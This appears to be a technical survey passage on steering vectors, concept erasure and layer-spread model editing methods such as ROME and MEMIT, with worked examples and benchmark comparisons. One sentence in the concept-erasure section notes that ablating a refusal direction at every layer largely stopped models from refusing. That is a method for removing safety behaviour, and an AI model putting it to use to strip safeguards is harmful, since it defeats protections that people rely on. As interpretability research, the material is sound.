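*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three related methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. The comparison is useful here because the methods depend on the shared-basis assumption to different degrees. None of them uses a difference of means, so the results don't directly measure how reliable ordinary steering vectors are.

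A task vector is the activation that a model produces after seeing several worked examples, such as English words with their French translations. Researchers insert it into a prompt with no examples at the layer it came from, so it doesn't need a map between layers. A function vector has the same purpose, but it is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads from several layers. Researchers add it at one layer, which implicitly uses the identity as the map from each head's layer to that one.

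Da Silva and colleagues counted how often each method reached at least 90% of the accuracy that the model achieves with five worked examples:

| Method | Share of model and task combinations |
|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 20% |
| Function vector, tuned strength and number of heads | 52% |
| Task vector | 35% |

All three rows use the best layer for each combination, so the success rate would probably be lower in real use. Tuning made a large difference, which suggests that strength and the choice of heads are major causes of failure. Task vectors often fail at their own layer, so drift isn't needed to explain why these methods are unreliable, though it may still affect function vectors. One could test for drift by using a causal map to carry each head's output to the insertion layer before summing the outputs.

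The third method, DoLa, tries to make answers more factual by comparing the final prediction with a logit-lens prediction from an earlier layer. It improved Llama 1 but did little for most other models. Da Silva and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answers both become sharply more likely at the same layer, so comparing with an earlier layer does little to separate them. A lens with a better map might detect the answers at an earlier layer, but this would help only if the correct answer appeared before the incorrect one.

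They found no clear link between reliability and features of model design such as the number of layers, vocabulary size or type of attention. But task vectors were more reliable in larger models, and worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. The best layer and strength varied widely by model and task, so researchers need to choose both separately for each model.

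### Erasing a concept at every layer

Concept erasure removes information instead of adding it. *LEACE* (2023) aims to stop any linear classifier from recovering a concept, such as a word's part of speech, while changing the activations as little as possible. For a concept that is either present or absent, let d be the difference of means, μ the overall mean and C the covariance matrix. The eraser is

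h − d · (dᵀC⁻¹(h − μ)) / (dᵀC⁻¹d)

Simply projecting out the direction gives

h − d · (dᵀh) / (dᵀd)

Both methods make the means of the two groups equal, which is enough to prevent any linear classifier from telling the groups apart. They remove content along the same direction but differ in how much they remove from each activation. LEACE accounts for correlations between dimensions, so it changes the activations least. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a later method, SPLINCE, which also preserves the activations' covariance with a chosen task.

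Erasing a concept at one layer doesn't stop a later layer from computing it again. LEACE therefore comes with a procedure called concept scrubbing, which erases the concept throughout the model:

1. Fit an eraser to the activations at the first layer and apply it.
2. Pass the erased activations to the next layer.
3. Fit a new eraser to what arrives there, and continue to the end.

The order matters because each erasure changes what later layers receive. Suppose the difference of means at layer 2 is (1, 1) in the unedited model. Layer 1 contributed (1, 0) and layer 2 added (0, 1), so only (0, 1) remains after erasure at layer 1. A projection fitted to the unedited model removes the direction (1, 1) and leaves (−0.5, 0.5), so a linear classifier can still detect the concept. A projection fitted to the new activations removes the whole remaining difference. The same sequential approach would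 also correct the double counting in steering with separate vectors.

Researchers sometimes remove one direction at every layer. Arditi and colleagues did this in 2024 with a direction for refusal and largely stopped models from refusing. This could have worked even if refusal has different directions at different layers, because removing the direction at one layer where refusal depends on it could be enough.

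Projecting out a single direction erases a concept much less completely than concept scrubbing does. If the direction has a cosine of 0.5 with a layer's own difference of means, projecting it out leaves 87% of that difference's length. It may also remove something unrelated that lies along the direction at that layer.

The risk-taking study took a middle course by projecting out separate directions at each layer. Its own-choice vectors kept more than 90% of their effect on behaviour when other methods' directions were removed from them before insertion, but only 40% when the same kind of directions were removed from the activations at every layer. The vectors evidently had little content along those directions when inserted, but their effect depended on content that later layers produced along them. The model may need some of this content to give any answer at all, so the drop doesn't show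 that the vectors share a single concept of risk.

### Moving a vector to another layer

Suppose a vector v works at layer l and we want to use it at a later layer, m. There are three reasonable ways to carry it over:

1. Re-estimate it. Run the original contrasting pairs again and take the difference of means at layer m. One run can record every layer, so this is usually the best choice if the pairs are available.
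2. Use a fitted map. Fit a regression or rotation from layer l to layer m on ordinary text and multiply v by its matrix, A. Leave out any constant offset, which cancels when one subtracts two averages. This is useful for a published vector or an autoencoder feature that comes without contrasting pairs.
3. Use a causal map. Add a small multiple of v at layer l, at the same positions as in actual steering. Average the change at layer m over many prompts and divide by the multiple. This estimates K·v, where K is the average Jacobian, without computing the whole matrix.

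Re-estimation and a fitted map both estimate the concept's direction at layer m. The causal map gives what the original vector becomes at that layer, which may be a different direction, as it was for the vectors of Sinii and colleagues. Moving a vector v to an earlier layer requires finding an x for which K·x is close to v. It is important to penalize the length of x, because K shrinks some directions almost to zero and an exact solution could be very long.

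A small example shows how the methods differ. Let v be (1, 0), and let the layers between l and m rotate any inserted vector by about 53 degrees, so K has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). In ordinary text, the concept tends to follow certain words, and attention copies an extra (0, 0.4) from those words by layer m. This extra vector accompanies v but isn't caused by it. The behaviour depends on the component along (0, 1) at layer m.

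| Method | Vector at layer m | Amount of (0, 1) at length one |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Re-estimated | (0.6, 1.2) | 0.89 |
| Fitted map | (0.6, 1.2) | 0.89 |
| Causal map | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 |

Inserting v at layer l also gives 0.80, so the causal map reproduces the original effect. The other two score higher only because the extra content happens to promote the behaviour. If attention had copied (0.4, 0) instead, they would have scored 0.62.

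Conversely, suppose we find (0, 1) at layer m and insert it unchanged at layer l. It arrives at layer m as (−0.8, 0.6), with 60% of the intended effect and a larger unwanted component. If we instead solve for the vector x at layer l that arrives as (0, 1), we get (0.8, 0.6).

A test on a real model should compare the moved vector with v at its own layer, v unchanged at layer m, and random vectors of the same length at layer m. Another useful control is a vector for an unrelated concept, passed through the same map. If it works too, the map may be pushing all vectors towards a few influential directions.

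Each comparison should cover several steering strengths and test random vectors at each one. In the risk-taking study, raising the strength eightfold made random vectors disturb the models' questionnaire answers five to nine times as much. Measuring the change on unrelated prompts, as Billa did, is also worthwhile because a vector can raise the target score while damaging the model's other behavior.

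A low cosine between v and the re-estimated vector can come from noise in either estimate, so it is worth repeating Henry's split-half check on both before attributing it to drift. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), most vectors had a split-half cosine of at least 0.91, but some image vectors for emotions and spatial relations scored only 0.45 to 0.84, low enough for noise to be mistaken for drift.

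## Editing weights: ROME, MEMIT and spreading a change over layers

A steering vector works only while someone keeps adding it. Model editing changes the weights so that the model itself adds the wanted vector whenever a particular subject appears. An edit to a single layer doesn't need a shared basis, but the popular methods for editing thousands of facts spread each change over several layers, and most of them use the identity map to do it.

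### ROME: one fact, one layer

Meng and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) alongside causal tracing. ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a lookup table. The key k is the list of values of the MLP's hidden units, and the value W·k is what the MLP adds to the stream. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris:

1. Run "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts, record the hidden units at the subject's last token, and average them. This gives the key k*.
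2. Use gradient descent to find a vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
3. Change W so that k* now produces v*, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let D be the change to W, r = v* − W·k* the change wanted in the value, and K a matrix with the keys of ordinary text as its columns. The disturbance to those keys is ‖D·K‖², which depends on K only through C = KKᵀ. Minimizing it subject to D·k* = r gives D·C = a·k*ᵀ for some vector a, and the constraint then determines a:

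D = r · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

D has rank one, so it can only add a multiple of r to the value for any input. For an input with key k, it adds r times (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*). If that ratio is 0.05 for the Eiffel Tower, D adds 5% of r to its value. The factor C⁻¹ gives less weight to key directions that are common in ordinary text, which helps to keep the edit specific to its subject.

ROME needs no map between layers because the key, the value and the matrix all belong to the same layer. It also runs the rest of the real network when searching for v*, so the search accounts for how later layers change the vector.

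### Does causal tracing show which layer to edit?

Meng and colleagues chose the layer from their tracing results, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing a fact says almost nothing about where to edit it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knows, edited each one at several layers, and scored success as

(new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

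for the target answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in this score. Adding the tracing effect for the same fact and layer raised this to 94.8%.

Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer. ROME averaged more than 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested, so there was little variation among those layers for tracing to explain. But they got similar results with scores for paraphrases and neighbouring facts, with fine-tuning, and with variants of the task such as erasing a fact. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance.

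They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information stored at others, and note that this would be surprising, since arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers does great damage. ROME's success at many depths doesn't require interchangeable layers, because ROME searches for a new value separately for each layer it edits. The vectors for "Paris" at layers 5 and 17 could therefore be unrelated.

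Causal tracing averaged over many facts may still be useful for choosing a range of layers to edit. In the original tests of MEMIT, ROME's successor, editing late MLPs with little causal effect worked considerably worse than editing the early-to-middle MLPs selected by tracing.

### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME copes badly with large numbers of facts. After 10,000 successive edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one only 50% of the time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, raised this to 99% with MEMIT, which edits all the facts together. At each layer it solves

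Δ = R · K₁ᵀ · (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, R the changes wanted in their values, and C₀ is a constant λ times the average of k·kᵀ over ordinary text. A larger λ protects existing knowledge more.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME forces the new key to produce exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT only minimizes the squared error. For a single fact with a = kᵀC₀⁻¹k, MEMIT's matrix produces a/(1 + a) of the wanted change, which is half when a = 1.

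Because a single layer falls short, MEMIT spreads the change:

1. At the last edited layer, L, use gradient descent to find the vector δ that gives the new answer when added to the activation at the subject's last token.
2. At the first edited layer, l, ask the MLP to write δ/(L − l + 1), and solve for Δ.
3. Run the edited model again, measure how much of the change is still missing at layer L, and ask the next layer for its share of that. Repeat up to layer L.

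*MetaKE* (2026) gives the general rule that each edited layer writes the remaining change divided by the number of layers still to edit, counting itself. In GPT-J the edited layers are 3 to 8, so they write 1/6, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and finally all of what remains at each step.

The shared-basis assumption enters in the second step. A vector found at layer 8 is written at layer 3, and *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that its size depends on the layer but its direction does not. MEMIT's justification is that the activation at L is the sum of everything written before it. Six writes of δ/6 would add up to δ if the rest of the sum stayed the same, but the layers in between respond to each write, which was Hewitt's objection to treating the stream as linear.

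### An example over layers 3 to 8

Let δ have length 1. If the layers in between don't respond and every write fits exactly, each layer contributes a sixth.

Now suppose that they do respond. Let each write keep its length on the way to layer 8 but turn, so that its cosine with the missing change falls by a factor of 0.73 per layer: 0.73 for a write at layer 7, 0.53 at layer 6, and 0.21 at layer 3. If a layer writes a fraction s of what is missing and it arrives with cosine c, the missing length is multiplied by

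√(1 − 2cs + s²)

In a third version, the least-squares fit also produces only half of each intended write, so s/2 replaces s. The table shows the length still missing after each edit.

| Layer | Share s | No response | Response | Response and half fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/6 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
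| 7 | 1/2 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

If the fit is exact, the edit reaches its target even when the earlier writes didn't have their intended effect, because layer 8 writes everything that is still missing and its write doesn't pass through another layer. But that write has length 0.55, more than three times the planned sixth, so spreading the edit has done little to reduce the change the last layer has to make.

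Dividing the change across layers also limits the harm from a wrong direction. A write brings the activation closer to the target only if s is less than 2c. At layer 3, 2c is 0.41, so writing a sixth of δ there moves the activation slightly closer to the target, while writing all of δ would move it further away.

### What the early layers contribute

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, measured each layer's contribution with simulated edits. They added MEMIT's share, δ/(L − l + 1), to the MLP's output at one layer without changing the weights. The contribution score is the resulting rise in the probability of the new answer. Because the weights don't change, a poor weight fit or interference from other edits can't affect the score.

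In Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, only the last layer scored close to 1. The other layers scored below 0.7, with lower scores farther from the last layer, and the first layer scored below 0.1 in all three models. When Li and colleagues instead optimized a separate vector for each layer, every layer scored close to 1.

The comparison confounds the vector's size with its direction. In a range of six layers, the first layer receives only a sixth of δ, which might not change the answer even if it were inserted at layer 8. The separately optimized vectors were not limited in size this way. Inserting the full δ at layer 3 and a sixth of it at layer 8 would separate the two effects.

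Li and colleagues also bound the error in the weights. Write R(l)* for the ideal change at layer l, R(L) for the one found at the last layer, and Q for the rest of the formula for Δ. Then

error ≤ (‖R(l)* − R(L)‖ + (L − l)·‖R(L)‖) · ‖Q‖

They conclude that the error grows with distance. The first term did grow when they measured it. But the factor L − l in the second term is much looser than necessary, because an earlier line of their proof has (L − l)/(L − l + 1), which never exceeds 1. For layer 3, that factor is 5/6 instead of 5. Their argument that the error also grows over successive edits is doubtful, because it relies on a matrix of past keys getting larger, but that matrix appears inside an inverse, where growth tends to make Q smaller.

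*From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the identity map more directly. The study applied MEMIT to layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3 8B and measured the cosine between what each layer wrote and the change it caused at layer 8. The cosine was 0.34 for layer 4, 0.41 for layer 5, 0.54 for layer 6 and 0.72 for layer 7. A write keeps its exact direction only if it is an eigenvector of the Jacobian between the two layers, and nothing in MEMIT makes it one. Small writes still help if the cosine is positive.

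### Drift, poor fit or interference?

These cosines describe the causal map, so they don't show how far the model's own direction for "Paris" turns between layers 4 and 8. They also come from full-sized edits, and in GPT-J MEMIT's δ can reach three quarters of the activation's length, which is too large to assume a linear response. Repeating the measurement with each write scaled to a tenth of its size would help separate turning from nonlinearity. If the cosines stayed the same, nonlinearity would matter little.

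Poor fit is at least as important. In *DOW-KE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT that restricts each update to key directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. In Llama 3 8B, each layer delivered only about half of the requested change. The part it delivered lost alignment on the way to layer 8, by a factor of roughly 0.73 per layer. At the end, 33% of the change was still missing.

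The formula from the worked example gives a rough idea of how the two causes combine. With the cosines that Liu and colleagues measured and a fit of one half, it can be compared with the missing share they found after each layer:

| | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Measured | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

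If the fit were perfect, the final figure would be zero even with the measured directions. Perfect directions with the same poor fit would reduce it to 0.25. On this account, the poor fit creates the gap and the turning of the directions increases it by about half.

The close match is partly luck. Liu and colleagues also tried writing the whole missing change at every layer instead of dividing it among them. After the first write, the activation was 19% further from the target than at the start, whereas the formula predicts it would be 5% closer. A write may grow as it passes through later layers, an effect the formula does not include.

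Spreading the change over several layers can still be worthwhile. MEMIT did better with more layers in the original tests, and in Llama 3, editing only layer 8 left 55% of the change missing, compared with 36% when editing all five layers. Each extra layer is another chance to make the part of the change that the other layers missed.

Interference between edits explains the cumulative damage better than misdirected shares do. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. When they made the edits one after another, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000, and the model lost new facts and general ability. When they solved for all 10,000 together, the model kept both. Misdirected shares would affect both procedures, so they can't be the main reason only sequential editing failed. The paper gives an update rule for successive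 edits that matches the joint solution at every step, apart from rounding errors.

### Better targets for each layer

Several later methods change how the edit reaches the earlier layers:

| Method | Where it looks for the target | Map between layers |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | The edited layer | None needed |
| MEMIT, AlphaEdit | The last edited layer | Identity, in equal shares |
| PMET | The last edited layer | Identity, with larger early shares |
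| BLUE | The first and last layers, separately | None needed |
| Forward replay | The first edited layer | The model's own forward pass |
| DOW-KE | The final output | Gradients through the whole model |

PMET divides by the square root of the number of remaining layers, so the first of six layers writes 41% of δ instead of 17%. This changes the size of the write but not its direction. *Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread for Precise Massive Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the shares of neighbouring layers perpendicular so that they don't duplicate each other. This changes the direction of the writes but doesn't ensure that they arrive at layer L as intended.

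Li and colleagues propose a remedy, BLUE, that edits only the first and last layers of the range and optimizes a separate target for each. When they tried optimizing every layer in turn, nearly all the optimization steps occurred at the first two. In Llama 3, optimization took 25 steps at layer 4, 11 at layer 5 and less than one on average at later layers.

BLUE improved 86 of 96 scores, by 36% on average, in tests of four editing methods on three models and two datasets, with 2,000 facts edited in successive batches of 100. The gains were largest where the original method was collapsing. For MEMIT on Llama 3, the share of neighbouring facts that survived rose from 52% to 84%. AlphaEdit, which was already stable, gained at most 4% on average in any model. When Li and colleagues edited 10,000 facts in one batch, BLUE often harmed other facts. On GPT-J, it raised MEMIT's success on paraphrases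 from 87% to 97% but lowered its score on neighbouring facts from 74% to 65%.

Liu and colleagues object that two separately optimized targets may not be compatible, since many different activations can produce the same answer. Their method, forward replay, optimizes a target only at the first edited layer, runs the model forward from there, and uses the resulting activations as targets for the later layers. With 2,000 facts in one batch, this raised MEMIT's success on paraphrases in Llama 3 from 79% to 93% and left only 3% of the change missing at layer 8. It did less well with successive batches, where Chen and colleagues found that it barely beat AlphaEdit's overall CounterFact score on Llama 3 and fell well below it on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. The fit still delivered only about half of each requested change.

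The paper's own method, DOW-KE, jointly optimizes what all the layers write, using the edited model's answer instead of an intermediate target. Both the poor fit and the response of later layers therefore affect every step of the optimization. DOW-KE keeps the part of the formula for Δ that determines which keys an update responds to. It had the best overall score in five of six combinations of model and dataset, and BLUE had the best in the sixth.

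A simpler correction would keep MEMIT's procedure but replace layer l's share of the change, δ/(L − l + 1), with a vector that becomes that share by the time it reaches layer L. One could solve for this vector using an averaged causal map and a penalty on the vector's length, as one would to move a steering vector to an earlier layer. This would correct the direction but not the poor fit.

### Checks after an edit

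Anyone who spreads a change over several layers should record, after updating each layer, how much of the change is still missing at layer L and the cosine between what the updated layer wrote and what arrived at layer L. If 95% of the change is still missing after the first few layers are updated, changing their weights brings little benefit.

It also helps to apply each layer's update alone, and then all of them except one. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad, without costing it accuracy* (2026), MEMIT edits to five layers made the model's confidence a worse guide to whether it was right. On the paper's measure, where 1 means no change, the full edit scored 0.62. Any single layer's update scored between 0.97 and 1.03, so testing the layers only one at a time would have missed the damage. Leaving one layer out gave 0.79 to 0.85.

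These tests should use the model's output instead of decoding what the edited MLPs wrote. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) traced MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL and found that most of the difference in favour of the new fact built up in later attention layers.

The standard CounterFact benchmark tests each edit with paraphrases of the edited fact and with neighbouring facts, which are about similar subjects. An edit passes on a paraphrase if the new answer is more probable than the old one, and on a neighbouring fact if the true answer stays more probable than the new one. Both tests are lenient. For MEMIT on Llama 3, Liu and colleagues counted 79% of paraphrases as successes by the usual measure, but the model generated the new answer for only 48%. Comparing the full output distributions before and after the edit is a stricter test for neighbouring facts. Reading some longer generated text is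 also worthwhile, because a fine-tuned GPT-J in the original MEMIT tests gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one 99% of the time, while its free text had become badly repetitive.

These checks need repeating as edits accumulate. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), the score on neighbouring facts fell continuously as MEMIT edited GPT-J one fact at a time.

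Growth in the norms of the edited matrices is an early warning of damage to the model. According to *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025), 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B made these norms more than ten times larger with MEMIT and twice as large with AlphaEdit, while the norms of matrices in other layers stayed the same. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) finds that the norms grow exponentially under a basic ROME-style update.

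Activations need a separate check, because they can shrink while the weights grow. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025), 2,000 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL roughly halved the length of activations at layer 40. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, and a causal map or lens fitted to the original model may no longer apply. Comparing the edited and original models' activation lengths on ordinary text, at several layers after the last edited one, would reveal the shrinkage.
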